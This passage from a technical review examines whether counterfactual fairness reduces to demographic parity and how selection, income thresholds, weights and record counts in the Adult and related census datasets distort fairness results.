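For race, the counterfactual effect was exactly zero rather than a range. It had to be zero because the graph that Rho and colleagues learned from the data, with some restrictions of their own, contained no causal path from race to the score. COMPAS therefore counts as counterfactually fair by race in their analysis, even though they attribute a difference of 23 to 28 percentage points between African-American and other defendants to spurious paths. They argue that this difference should still count as unfair because nobody knows everything that lies on those paths.

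## Does counterfactual fairness ask for more than equal rates between groups?

Rho and colleagues count COMPAS as counterfactually fair by race despite the large gap between African-American and other defendants. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that a predictor with such a gap cannot be counterfactually fair under the usual causal models. They offer proofs that every counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity, and that a trivial change makes every predictor with demographic parity counterfactually fair.

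The proof that counterfactual fairness leads to parity needs a condition that census samples may not meet, and the proof that parity leads to counterfactual fairness shows much less than it seems to. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) nevertheless treats the equivalence of parity and counterfactual fairness as settled. If both proofs held, an auditor could test for counterfactual fairness by comparing women's and men's rates, without a causal model.

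### Why counterfactual fairness usually implies equal rates

Rosenblatt and Witter conclude that the noise variables have the same distribution in every group. They reason that noise variables have no causes in the model, by definition, and that a protected attribute such as sex has none either, which they say is true of every causal model they know. But the conclusion also requires the noise term for sex to be independent of the other noise terms, and the absence of arrows into sex does not guarantee that.

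The proof compares women with the men they would have been.

1. Under counterfactual fairness, each woman would have the same chance of a positive prediction as a man, so the rate for all women would also stay the same.
2. Women and men have the same distribution of noise, and the model's equations turn noise and sex into a record. As men, the women would therefore have the same mix of records as the actual men, and the same rate of positive predictions.
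3. The women's actual rate therefore equals the men's.

If Ŷ₁ is the prediction after setting sex to male, then

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ₁ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ₁ = 1 | A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Step 2 also holds for unfair predictors and recorded incomes, so the total effect of sex equals the raw gap under the same condition. In the marriage example, if the women had been men, they would have had the men's marriage rate and incomes, so their high-income rate would have risen from 10% to the men's 28%.

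In *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) prove that counterfactual fairness implies equal admission rates for men and women in a model of university admissions. The proof holds even if a hidden factor affects both an applicant's choice of department and their chance of admission, as long as it does not also affect sex. In 1973, Berkeley admitted 44.2% of 8,442 male applicants and 34.6% of 4,321 female applicants, a difference too large to be due to chance. Under these assumptions, that difference alone shows that admissions were not counterfactually fair in the original sense, which also forbids effects of sex through choice of department.

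A definition that forbids only some causal routes is harder to test. Bhadane and colleagues also examined records of 5,239 doctoral students at a Dutch university, which awarded a distinction to 6.57% of the men and 3.68% of the women. The gap remained within academic fields, which points to a direct effect of sex if nothing hidden affects both field and award. Once they allowed for such a hidden cause, they could not tell from the data whether sex had a direct effect.

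If sex shares no causes with the other columns, its total effect on income in Adult equals the 19.5-point gap between men and women, whatever the rest of the graph looks like. Under the same assumption, its total effect on holding a high-level occupation in the Dutch census equals the 29.9-point gap. Zhang and colleagues' direct effect and effect through marriage add up to 22.1 points in the Dutch data, so the other 7.8 points would have to come from other routes, such as education, or from the way effects combine.

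Some fairness scores therefore measure only parity. Robertson and colleagues scored FairPFN on the Adult dataset by the average effect of race on its predictions. If race shares no causes with the other columns, this effect equals the difference between the groups' average predictions, which can be calculated without counterfactual records.

The condition can fail when women and men in a sample differ in something that sex does not affect. In the earlier age example, 60% of the women and 40% of the men are under 35. A predictor that flags everyone aged 35 or over flags 40% of the women and 60% of the men. It is counterfactually fair, because changing a person's sex does not change their age, but it misses parity by 20 percentage points. COMPAS can pass in Rho and colleagues' analysis for a similar reason.

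Silva adds that path-specific fairness does not imply parity either. A lender who accepts the effect of sex on working hours also accepts the resulting gap in approvals.

### When the record leaves the noise uncertain

Kusner and colleagues had already linked the two criteria in an appendix to their original paper. Their lemma states two conditions that together guarantee parity:

- The record and the protected attribute determine all the noise that the predictor uses.
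- Any recorded columns that the predictor uses are independent of the attribute, given that noise.

With the equation hours = 36 + 6 × sex + noise, a lender can calculate the noise exactly. If the noise has the same distribution in both groups and averages zero, the fair score of 0.28 + 0.02 × noise averages 0.28 for both women and men. The unfair score of 0.02 × hours − 0.5 averages 0.22 for women and 0.34 for men.

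Categorical variables often break the condition. In the earlier example, a woman works more than 45 hours if her noise value, which lies between 0 and 1, exceeds 0.8, and a man does if his exceeds 0.6. Knowing someone's sex and hours category narrows the noise to a range but doesn't give its exact value, so FairLearning can only give an average.

| Weekly hours | Share of women | Women's score | Share of men | Men's score |
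|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 or fewer | 80% | 0.40 | 60% | 0.30 |
| More than 45 | 20% | 0.90 | 40% | 0.80 |

Women's and men's scores both average 0.50, but a lender who approves everyone above 0.50 approves 20% of the women and 40% of the men. The scores also fail counterfactual fairness. Comparing approval rates reveals the problem without any counterfactuals, which makes it a useful check on census data, where many columns hold categories.

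### Does parity lead to counterfactual fairness?

For the other direction, Rosenblatt and Witter take any predictor that satisfies parity and call its output u. They treat u as the person's noise and define a new predictor that returns u unchanged. Parity makes u independent of sex, as the noise is required to be. Changing a person's sex does not change their noise, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair, and it makes the same predictions as the original.

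Silva objects that the proof confuses a calculated number with a cause. The predictor calculates u from a person's record, which might have been different had the person's sex been different, so u might have changed too, even if it is called "noise". Rosenblatt and Witter accept that parity may not be enough when someone else has specified the causal model. In their theorem, the modeller may choose the model after the predictor, so the theorem shows that each predictor with parity is fair in some model, but that model may not describe the people the predictor judges.

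Suppose there are two models of X, a person's weekly hours relative to the average for their sex. In both models, X = U for women, where U is noise with a symmetric distribution around zero. For men, X = U in the first model and X = −U in the second. Both models produce the same data because U and −U have the same distribution. A lender that approves everyone whose X is above zero approves half of each sex, so the rule satisfies parity in both models.

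| Woman's X | Decision | As a man, if men's X = U | As a man, if men's X = −U |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | approve | +4, approve | −4, reject |
| +1 | approve | +1, approve | −1, reject |
| −1 | reject | −1, reject | +1, approve |
| −4 | reject | −4, reject | +4, approve |

Rosenblatt and Witter's construction would approve the rule in both models, even though every decision depends on sex in one and none does in the other. The lender could make the rule counterfactually fair in both by using only the distance from the average and ignoring its direction, but then it couldn't distinguish long hours from short ones.

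Two observers who believed different causal models would agree on parity here but disagree on counterfactual fairness. *Implementing Causal Perception* treats parity as relative to an observer's causal model as well, because different models can also imply different data.

Silva's own counterexample covers the cases in between. X has a normal distribution in each group, and the values of X a person would have as a woman and as a man have correlation ρ, which cannot be determined from the data. Under the lender's rule, the share of people whose decision depends on their sex is arccos(ρ)/π.

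| Correlation ρ | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that would change | 0% | 14% | 33% | 50% | 100% |

Parity holds exactly in every column of this table. Even at a correlation of 0.9, one person in seven would get a different decision.

With strong enough assumptions, parity leads to counterfactual fairness. Suppose X = A + noise, where A and the noise are independent and normal, and a person's noise would be the same if their A were different. A linear predictor of A and X that satisfies parity can then use only X − A, which is the noise. Silva argues that this result depends on the noise staying the same when A changes, and that no experiment could confirm that assumption.

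*A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more familiar example of parity holding while individuals lose out. A university could admit equal shares of men and women but choose only the women who had faced the fewest barriers. The equal opportunity criterion would allow the same selection among qualified women.

### Simple methods against causal ones

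Rosenblatt and Witter also ran experiments on the law school data, loan applications from the company Home Credit, and synthetic healthcare records. They used no census data, and their paper gives detailed results only for the law school data.

They tested two simple methods that correct an ordinary predictor's scores. One assumes normally distributed scores and calculates

fair score = μ + σ × (score − μₐ) / σₐ

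where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of everyone's scores, and μₐ and σₐ are those of the person's own group. The other works with percentiles, so that someone at the 70th percentile of their group gets the score at the 70th percentile of the whole population.

The three existing methods were meant to be Kusner and colleagues' Levels 1, 2 and 3. But Rosenblatt and Witter call fairness through unawareness Level 1, and that method still uses columns that race and sex affect. Silva calls the substitution puzzling.

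They used the Kruskal-Wallis test, which compares groups' average ranks, to check for parity among four groups defined by race and sex. The p-value is the probability of differences at least as large as those observed if predictions had the same distribution in every group, so a tiny value is strong evidence against parity.

| Method | Error | p-value for parity |
|---|---|---|
| All columns, no correction | 0.881 | below 10⁻¹⁷⁸ |
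| Unawareness | 0.933 | below 10⁻⁴⁷ |
| Level 2 | 0.936 | 0.951 |
| Level 3 | 0.908 | below 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Normal correction | 0.919 | 0.983 |
| Percentile correction | 0.921 | 0.998 |

Rosenblatt and Witter say their simple methods beat all three existing ones on fairness, accuracy and efficiency. The accuracy claim is wrong for Level 3, which has a smaller error than either simple method. The simple methods are slightly more accurate than Level 2, the only existing method that passes the parity test, and they need no causal model.

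Level 3 fails the parity test because what it treats as noise still differs between groups, most clearly for the LSAT. The method equalises the groups' averages but not the rest of their distributions. Silva replies that such a result shows that the causal model is wrong for these data and is not evidence against the definition. That is right, but a simple comparison of groups was enough to reveal an error in a causal method.

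Rosenblatt and Witter also propose that a fair method should keep the order of people within each group. Their simple methods do this by design, while the existing ones changed the order of a random sample of 40 Black men. Silva finds this unsurprising, because methods that use different information about noisy grades will rank people differently. In Silva's test, the ranking from an ordinary regression agreed poorly with students' actual grades, so it is unclear why anyone should preserve it.

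Preserving the order can also conflict with counterfactual fairness. Suppose a woman's score is the sum of two noise terms, one for her job and one for her schooling, and being a man would double the job term's effect.

| | Job noise | Schooling noise | Score as a woman | Score as a man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Beth | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A method that keeps the order must put Beth ahead of Anna if they are women and Anna ahead of Beth if they are men. A counterfactually fair method must give each of them the same score either way, so it cannot produce both rankings.

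### Links to other group measures

Counterfactual fairness can also coincide with group measures other than parity. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, consider a protected attribute that has no effect on the true outcome and appears related to it only because of a fault in the data. The kind of fault determines which group measure is equivalent to counterfactual fairness.

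| Fault | Example | Equivalent measure |
|---|---|---|
| The attribute affects how the outcome is recorded | Police record more of one group's crimes | demographic parity |
| The attribute and the outcome affect who is in the data | Sick people and richer people get more lab tests | equalized odds |
| The attribute and the other columns affect who is in the data | A bank has records only of people who chose it | calibration |

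Equalized odds applies the equal opportunity requirement to people whose true outcome is negative as well. Calibration requires a given prediction to be right equally often in each group.

Anthis and Veitch tested this on the Adult census income dataset with an invented protected attribute. They assigned it to half the people and usually changed those people's recorded race to "Other". They then introduced each fault in turn and trained a predictor that averages over both values of the attribute.

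| Fault | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording of the outcome | −0.001 | 0.091 | −0.816 |
| Selection by outcome | 0.132 | −0.002 | 0.223 |
| Selection by other columns | 0.143 | 0.079 | 0.004 |

In each row, the only gap close to zero is the one the theory predicts. The experiment also suggests that the drop in accuracy usually seen with fair predictors can be misleading. When trained on wrongly recorded outcomes, the fair predictor was less accurate than an ordinary one on data with the same fault (77.0% against 82.8%) but more accurate on data without it (82.0% against 80.3%).

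Applying these equivalences to sex in the real Adult data would be risky. Sex probably affects income through marriage, occupation and hours, whereas the invented attribute had no effect on income. The theorem also assumes that causal effects never cancel exactly. The model with X = −U breaks this assumption, because sex affects a man's X but X has the same distribution in both groups. Many parity methods work by making the effects of sex cancel, so the assumption is least likely to hold for the predictors they produce.

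### Parity among people with the same ability

Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, prove an equivalence with a narrower kind of parity. In their model, a student's ability, V, does not depend on gender. Ability, gender and chance produce the student's coursework, and coursework leads to later grades. A predictor is then counterfactually fair if and only if, at every level of ability v, predictions have the same distribution for both genders:

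P(Ŷ ≤ y | V = v, A = 0) = P(Ŷ ≤ y | V = v, A = 1) for every y

The proof requires V to be a function of the student's coursework and gender, so that abduction can recover it. It also depends on an unusual kind of counterfactual, which keeps the student's ability but redraws the chance element. If a noisy neighbour spoiled a girl's homework, the usual method would give her male counterfactual the same neighbour, while this one would redraw whether he had a noisy neighbour at all. Her coursework could therefore change even in a counterfactual that left her gender the same.

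Redrawing the noise turns an individual comparison into a comparison of groups. A girl's counterfactual becomes a random boy of the same ability, so it doesn't matter whether noise acts in the same direction for boys and girls. The usual counterfactual keeps the girl's own noise, so the direction would matter if, for example, coursework equaled ability plus noise for girls and ability minus noise for boys.

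The strictness of counterfactual fairness depends on V. If V were the same for everyone, the criterion would only require equal rates between groups, which is ordinary parity. For the Dutch census, V could be age group and country of birth, with every other column redrawn, which is in effect what sequential transport does with categories. Counterfactual fairness would then require equal rates for men and women of the same age group and country of birth, which anyone could check with a table.

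To produce a fair predictor, Generali Lince and colleagues correct the scores of an existing one.

1. Sort people into narrow bands of V.
2. Find each person's percentile among members of their own group in that band.
3. Look up the score at that percentile in each group, and average these scores, weighted by the groups' shares of the population.

If girls at the 70th percentile in a band score 12 and boys at the same percentile score 14, a girl at that percentile gets 13, the average of the two, when the groups are equally large. The guaranteed limit on unfairness shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of records, so halving the limit takes about eight times as many records.

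They compared this with a method that corrects percentiles without using V and so is meant only to achieve ordinary parity. In a simulation, a student's main feature rose with V in one group and fell with V in the other, much like U and −U. All the fair methods satisfied ordinary parity. Among people with the same V, however, the parity method left a quarter of the original unfairness, while the new method left none. The new method's error was 18% larger.

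The law school results are harder to interpret. All figures in this table are relative to the uncorrected predictor, so an unfairness of 0.1 means that a tenth of that predictor's unfairness remains.

| Source of V | Method | Error | Unfairness at the same V | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal model | Predict from V alone | 1.086 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Causal model | Ordinary parity | 1.052 | 0.088 | 0.005 |
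| Causal model | New method | 1.054 | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| Neural network | Predict from V alone | 1.003 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Neural network | Ordinary parity | 1.024 | 16.6 | 0.007 |
| Neural network | New method | 1.002 | 0.20 | 0.77 |

Generali Lince and colleagues write that the parity method fails to reduce unfairness at the same V when V comes from the causal model, but it removes 91% of that unfairness, and the new method removes 99%. When V comes from a neural network, the parity method makes this unfairness 16.6 times as large. However, a predictor that uses only the network's V still has 69% of the original parity gap between Black and white students, so this V must differ by race. The method assumes that it does not, so the neural network results are weak evidence about counterfactual fairness.

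### A parity baseline for census data

A simple parity method is a suitable baseline on census data if the aim is to remove every effect of sex, and if the women and men in the sample have similar distributions of traits that sex cannot affect, such as age and birthplace. The filters used to create the Adult dataset probably did not leave such a sample. If they did not, the baseline should equalise rates between women and men who match on those traits. Ordinary parity is the wrong target if the modeller accepts some effects of sex, such as its effect on hours worked.

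The percentile correction would be a good baseline because it needs no causal graph and works with any income predictor. It is already counterfactually fair when the predictor's score rises with a single continuous column and a woman's male counterfactual has the same rank among men as she has among women. Causal methods that make this assumption about rank, such as fairadapt, could not improve on the correction in this simple case. They can do better when changing sex would change the order of people within a group, as with Anna and Beth.

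A causal method therefore has to be scored with a measure that pairs each person with their counterfactual, such as the switch rate or the average size of the change. For the ten women scored earlier, comparing two groups could have produced the average change of 0.125 but not the switch rate of 40%. Robertson and colleagues included a method for equal rates in their Adult comparison, but they scored it by the average effect. A method that succeeds in equalizing rates should score well on that measure whether or not it treats individuals fairly.

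The causal method should also beat the baseline at the same AUC, and under causal models other than the one used to train it. In at least one of those models, changing people's sex should also change their ranks. If every model preserves ranks, the test rules out by assumption much of what could make parity unfair to individuals.

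## How do the census samples themselves distort the results?

The parity baseline and the causal methods both learn about men and women from the people in the dataset. Adult has twice as many men as women because Barry Becker, who compiled it, kept only people with paid work and some income. Every woman in it has a job, so a causal model fitted to Adult will give every man a female counterfactual who also has a job. In the United States in 1994, many of those men would have had no paid work if they had been born female.

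### Ignorability

Ignorability is the assumption that one group would on average look just like the other if its protected attribute had been different. Formally, if X(a) is the record a person would have with the protected attribute A set to a, then X(a) is independent of A for every value a. A randomised drug trial satisfies this assumption because a coin toss decides who gets the drug, so the untreated patients would on average have responded as the treated ones did if they had received it.

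In *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) point out that most causal models in fairness research imply ignorability. In these models, nothing causes sex, and the noise terms are independent of one another. The previous section used the same assumption to derive equal rates from counterfactual fairness.

For law school applicants, ignorability means that the men who applied would, if born female, have looked like the women who applied. In the 1950s, many of those men would not have gone to college if they had been born female, so they would have had no grades to compare. Fawkes and colleagues also imagine an applicant whose disability halves the hours they can study. Someone who reaches law school despite this is probably exceptional, and might have outperformed nearly everyone without the disability. A standard model's counterfactual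 for them would be an average applicant without a disability.

Ignorability is easier to accept for birth sex in a whole population, because sex at birth is close to random. It is harder to accept when entry to the dataset depends on things that sex affects. Suppose a survey covers 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and 300 women and 600 men have enough work and income to enter the dataset. (These numbers are invented, but the ratio is close to Adult's.) If the 1,000 men had been women, about 300 of them would have qualified. So at most about 300 of the 600 men in the dataset would still be in it, and the rest would have had no job or almost no income. A standard model fitted to the dataset assigns all 600 a job as women, so it is wrong about at least half of them.

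### The bound

Fawkes and colleagues turn this into a test. Let S = 1 mean that a person is in the dataset, and let S₁ be the value S would take if the person were a man. They prove that ignorability holds within the dataset only if, for every record x that a woman can have,

P(S = 1 | X = x, A = 0) / P(S = 1 | A = 0) = P(S₁ = 1 | X = x, A = 0) / P(S = 1 | A = 1)

The numerator on the right is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1. This gives

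P(S = 1 | X = x, A = 0) ≤ P(S = 1 | A = 0) / P(S = 1 | A = 1)

Nobody needs to know the two inclusion rates to calculate the limit, because Bayes' rule expresses their ratio through the shares of women and men:

limit = [P(A = 0 | S = 1) × P(A = 1)] / [P(A = 1 | S = 1) × P(A = 0)]

The Adult dataset is 33% female. If the population is half female, the limit on the chance of any kind of woman entering the dataset is 0.33 / 0.67, or about 0.49. If any kind of woman had a higher chance than that, no standard model could produce the true counterfactuals.

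Fawkes and colleagues use a World Bank estimate that 50.9% of Americans were female in 1994, which lowers the limit to 0.475. Their text gives 0.477 because of rounding. The discrepancy is larger for the law school data, where the limit is 0.753 in their results table and 0.789 in their appendix. The arithmetic in the appendix is correct, but it uses 49.7% as the female share of Americans in 1998, and the male and female shares look swapped. Swapping them back gives 0.770. The law school figures don't affect the result for Adult.

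One argument is that the Adult dataset included every woman in the census who met Becker's conditions, so each such woman's chance of inclusion was 1, far above the limit.

### Replies to the argument

That last step is wrong as stated, because Adult comes from the Current Population Survey, not a census. The survey reached about 150,000 of roughly 260 million people each year, so a working woman's chance of being in Adult was below one in a thousand, well under the limit.

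The argument can be repaired. Suppose the survey reached a share s of the population without regard to sex, and that shares q₀ of women and q₁ of men met Becker's conditions. For a woman who met them, the equation becomes

s / (s × q₀) = (s × p) / (s × q₁)

where p is her chance of also meeting them as a man. The sampling rate s cancels, leaving p = q₁ / q₀, which is about 2 for Adult. No probability can be 2, so the conclusion of Fawkes and colleagues survives their mistake about the source.

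But the bound rules out only the counterfactuals in which men become women. For women who become men, the same equation requires every kind of man in Adult to have had the same chance, about one half, of meeting the conditions if he had been a woman. That is possible but hard to believe, because a married father would surely have been less likely than a single man to have a paid job as a woman. Splitting the 600 men in the invented survey by marital status shows how much this could matter.

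| | Men in the dataset | Of these, would also qualify as women | High income, as men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 300 | 240 | 15% |
| Married | 300 | 60 | 45% |

Because sex at birth is random, the 300 women in the dataset match the 300 men in the third column. As men, 240 of them would be single and 60 married, provided that all of them would still qualify for the dataset. If income depends on nothing else, 21% would have a high income. A standard model would predict that half of them would be married and 30% would have a high income. If 11% of the women actually have a high income, the model would estimate the total effect of sex at 19 points, when the true effect is 10.

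The model could instead understate the effect if only unusually determined women kept their jobs, because those women might have earned more than the average man, as with the disabled applicant. Adult contains nobody without work, so it cannot show which is the case.

This affects some earlier results more than others. Davi Valério and colleagues' conclusion that classifiers on Adult are unfair to women depended mostly on changing men into women, the direction the bound rules out. Sequential transport changed women into men, a direction in which the problem is likely but not proven. Path-specific effects require the same independent noise, and Fawkes and colleagues extend their objection to the experiments on Adult by Chiappa and Gillam and by Nabi and Shpitser.

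One could try to keep the standard models by reinterpreting their counterfactuals. The comparison could cover only people who would be in the dataset as either sex, but nobody can identify them. Or it could change a person's sex at the moment they enter the dataset. Fawkes and colleagues reply that the person's schooling and earlier work would already be settled by then, so the right test would be an attribute flip. They conclude that a predictor trained on a standard model is guaranteed only to satisfy demographic parity within the dataset.

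A better remedy for Adult is to restore the people Becker removed. KDD Census-Income includes adults without paid work from the same 1994 survey, and it is 52% female. A modeller could fit the causal model to all of its adults, treating "no job" as a value of occupation. Removing the children would not distort the results, because sex does not affect age, but removing people without jobs would.

The Dutch extract is 50.1% female, so its limit is close to 1 for both sexes and the test cannot detect anything. Fawkes and colleagues warn that passing the test is not evidence that a standard model is right. The extract leaves out people whose profession is unknown or is one of several mid-level ones, and sex could influence who is left out even though the extract has almost equal numbers of men and women.

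None of this helps when race is the protected attribute. Fawkes and colleagues leave race out of their analysis because they don't think ignorability is reasonable for it in any population. In the United States, a child's race is correlated from birth with the family's education, wealth and neighbourhood. The survey sample is also selective. According to a note reproduced in Hugging Face's *Adult Census Income Dataset*, the survey's weights match estimates of the civilian population outside institutions, which leaves out prisoners. Black men were much more likely than white men to be in prison, so a white man in the survey might not have been in it if he had been Black.

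### The $50,000 line

Even with the right people in the sample, Adult records only whether each person's income is above $50,000. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) wanted to know how much the results depend on that threshold. Adult does not include exact incomes, so they had to find the survey records it was drawn from.

"Retiring Adult" reconstructed the Adult dataset from the 1994 survey files at IPUMS, which have more than 400 candidate columns, using a column only if every row in Adult had an exact match. Thirteen of Adult's 15 columns, counting the outcome, met this test. Native country also matched once Russia and Guyana were treated as "unknown", but no column matched the survey weight exactly. Becker's conditions for selecting Adult's records, except the one on the weight, gave 49,531 records, 689 more than Adult has.

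The median income was $26,000. An income of $50,000 was at the 76th percentile overall, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. Ding and colleagues describe these as percentiles for the United States, but the figures match the shares of high earners in Adult, so they probably describe people who met Becker's conditions. In KDD Census-Income, which also covers children and people without jobs, 94% of people have incomes below $50,000.

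Because few women and Black people in the census samples are high earners, a predictor can look very accurate on both groups by almost always predicting that a person is not a high earner.

| | Everyone | Black people | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile of $50,000 | 76th | 88th | 89th |
| Accuracy of a logistic regression | 85% | 91.4% | 92.7% |
| Approximate lead over always answering "no" | 9 points | 3 points | 4 points |

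The figures imply an accuracy of about 81% for men, 11 points better than always answering "no". So the predictor is more accurate for women but has learned much less about them. Ding and colleagues call the higher accuracy for women unusual, since models often perform worse on historically disadvantaged groups.

They then raised the income threshold from $6,000 to about $70,000 and trained new predictors at each step, with and without one of three fairness methods. The first re-encodes the records before training, the second adds a constraint during training, and the third sets a separate decision cut-off for each group after training. Achieving equal rates reduced accuracy much more near $25,000 than near $50,000. When the training constraint enforced demographic parity, the violation of equal opportunity grew steadily as the threshold rose. At the highest thresholds, there were too few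 positive cases to compare the methods on equal opportunity.

These tests used only group measures. Under ignorability, the average counterfactual change in a predictor's output equals the gap between groups, so the demographic parity results also apply to that average. Individual-level measures need their own test, but a small example shows that the income threshold matters for them too. Suppose a predictor estimates people's incomes and compares the estimates with the threshold, and that each of these ten invented women would get an estimate 30% higher as a man.

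| Estimate as a woman, $1,000s | 10 | 14 | 17 | 20 | 21 | 23 | 24 | 30 | 42 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate as a man, $1,000s | 13 | 18.2 | 22.1 | 26 | 27.3 | 29.9 | 31.2 | 39 | 54.6 | 78 |

With the income threshold at $50,000, changing sex would change the prediction for only one of the ten women, whose estimated income is $42,000, so the switch rate is 10%. With the threshold at $25,000, the prediction would change for four of them, so the rate is 40%. Sex has the same proportional effect on every estimate in both cases. A low switch rate on the Adult dataset may therefore mean only that most women's estimates are too far below the threshold for their sex to change the prediction.

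The income cutoff probably also makes the loss of accuracy from counterfactual fairness look small. A method that discards most of its information about women loses at most about 4 points of accuracy on them, because predicting that every woman earns less than the cutoff is already right 89% of the time.

### The replacement data

Ding and colleagues propose five new prediction tasks to replace Adult. They take the records from the American Community Survey, a mandatory survey that the Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million households a year. ACSIncome, the task closest to Adult, has 1,664,500 records for 2018. It uses each person's own total income, which avoids Adult's problem with couples who file tax returns together. Always predicting the lower income group is correct 63.1% of the time, and a model made of many decision trees is correct 79.7% of the time, so there is more to learn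 than in Adult.

ACSIncome uses Becker's conditions on age, working hours and income. If a smaller share of women than men meets these conditions, the argument about selection also applies to ACSIncome. Some of the other tasks are less exposed to this problem.

| Task | Question | Who is included | Could sex affect inclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | income over $50,000? | over 16, with work and over $100 of income | yes |
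| ACSPublicCoverage | public health insurance? | under 65, income below $30,000 | yes |
| ACSTravelTime | commute over 20 minutes? | over 16 and employed | yes |
| ACSMobility | same address a year ago? | aged 18 to 35 | hardly |
| ACSEmployment | employed? | aged 16 to 90 | hardly |

ACSEmployment looks like the best of the five tasks for counterfactuals about sex. The task is to predict whether a person is employed, but Becker's conditions already determine the answer for everyone in Adult, because they admit only people who reported working hours above zero.

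The new data are also broken down by state, and the results differ widely between states. Re-encoding the records cut the parity gap in ACSIncome by 10 points in some states and by almost nothing in others. Separate cut-offs lowered accuracy by less than 1 point in some states and by nearly 5 in others. A predictor with equal rates by race in one state often had unequal rates when Ding and colleagues applied it in another. The gaps changed much less over time. A predictor that satisfied parity in 2014 still did so in 2018, although its accuracy fell slightly.

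Under ignorability, a counterfactually fair predictor must give men and women equal rates of positive predictions, so one that loses this parity when applied to another state is not counterfactually fair there. The modeller also has to choose whether to compare a woman with men in her state or with men nationwide. This matters for a rank-based method because the man at the 70th percentile of working hours in her state may work more or less than the man at the 70th percentile nationally.

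Ding and colleagues also compare results on the 1994 and 2018 data. The share of high earners that a predictor correctly identified was 11.5 percentage points lower for Black people than for white people in 1994 and 14.8 points lower in 2018. They conclude that neither more data nor social progress necessarily reduces such gaps. However, the two years are not directly comparable, because inflation and growth moved the $50,000 threshold from the 76th percentile of the sample to about the 63rd, and their experiments show that the gaps change with the threshold.

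### Cleaning and counting

Researchers who all say that they used Adult have often used different sets of records.

| Records | Who used or listed them | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 48,842 | UCI's full dataset | 32,561 for training and 16,281 for testing |
| 45,222 | UCI's count of complete records | no missing values |
| 49,531 | Ding and colleagues | reconstruction without the condition on weights |
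| 32,560 | Simson and colleagues | training file minus one record |
| 65,123 | Zhang and colleagues, Wu and colleagues | full dataset plus a second copy of the test file |

The fourth row is from *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025), which presents FairGround, a collection of 44 fairness datasets. A record would go missing if software read the first person's answers as column names.

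The explanation in the last row is inferred only from the total number of records, and another extract could have the same total by coincidence. If the data do include the test file twice, this probably has little effect on the classifiers' accuracy. Zhang and colleagues reduced 11 columns to two values each, which allows at most 2,048 different records, so nearly every test record would have matched a training record anyway.

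Repeated records affect the causal graph more, because they make every dependence look better supported in the PC algorithm's tests. If a simple chi-squared test gives 5.0 on the original data, the p-value is 0.025, and the algorithm removes the link at Zhang and colleagues' threshold of 0.01. If duplicating records adds a third more data in the same proportions, the statistic rises to 6.67 and the p-value falls just below 0.01, so the algorithm keeps the link even though no more people were surveyed.

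Missing answers are another form of selection. Sex could affect whether a person's occupation or type of employer is missing from Adult, through the kind of work they do. Deleting incomplete records would then remove women and men at different rates. By default, the FairGround software instead fills gaps in categorical columns with a placeholder. That keeps everyone in the data, but a causal model must then treat "unknown" as a possible effect of sex and predict whether a woman's unknown occupation would still be unknown if she were a man.

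Leaving out the survey weights can change the results too. Suppose half the women in a sample come from small states, where each record stands for 1,000 people and 6% of the women have a high income. The other half come from large states, where each record stands for 3,000 people and 14% of the women have a high income. The unweighted rate is 10%, but the rate in the population is 12%. Ignoring the weights also shifts a woman's rank among women, which changes her counterfactual under any method that matches ranks. Researchers can probably ignore the weights if they only want to compare two methods on the same records, but not if they report the effect of sex on American incomes.

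Merging groups can hide unfairness altogether. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) scored one uncorrected predictor on ACSPublicCoverage by how far any group's rate of positive predictions was from the overall rate, as a share of that rate.

| How they formed the groups | Largest deviation |
|---|---|
| Two groups, advantaged and disadvantaged | 4.6% |
| Sex, age and race, one trait at a time | 17% |
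| Every combination of the three | 48% |

Part of the increase is noise, because the smallest groups have the least reliable rates. Still, someone who tested only two groups might have decided that the predictor needed no correction. Merging groups can also hide differences in counterfactual scores. If changing race to white raised Black people's scores by 0.1 and lowered those of an equal number of Asian people by 0.1, the average change for a combined "non-white" group would be zero.

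Class imbalance is the easiest of these problems to deal with. Simson and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of actual positives and the share of actual negatives that the predictor gets right. A predictor that always answers "no" scores 50%, however rare the positive outcome is. Balanced accuracy would have made it much easier to see whether Chen and Zhu's predictors had learned anything from Adult.

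### Does another benchmark give another winner?

Simson and colleagues tested seven fairness methods on 136 combinations of dataset and protected attribute. They trained each method and an uncorrected logistic regression five times per combination, for a total of 5,440 models. No method was consistently the best, and rankings changed considerably from one combination to the next. In many cases a method had practically no effect, changing the scores by 0.01 or less.

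They also looked at which features of a dataset best predicted how well a method would do. The most important overall was how easily a classifier can infer the protected attribute from the other columns. Cornacchia and colleagues found that sex is easy to infer in Adult, so a method that does well there may do worse on data where the protected attribute is harder to infer.

The usual benchmarks are Adult, COMPAS and a German credit dataset. Three of the methods that Simson and colleagues compare never came first on either fairness measure on these datasets, but each came first somewhere in the full collection. A researcher who used only the usual benchmarks might have discarded all three methods. Simson and colleagues also chose 22 combinations whose results resemble one another as little as possible. These include the Dutch census, with age as the protected attribute, but not Adult. KDD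 Census-Income is not in the full collection.

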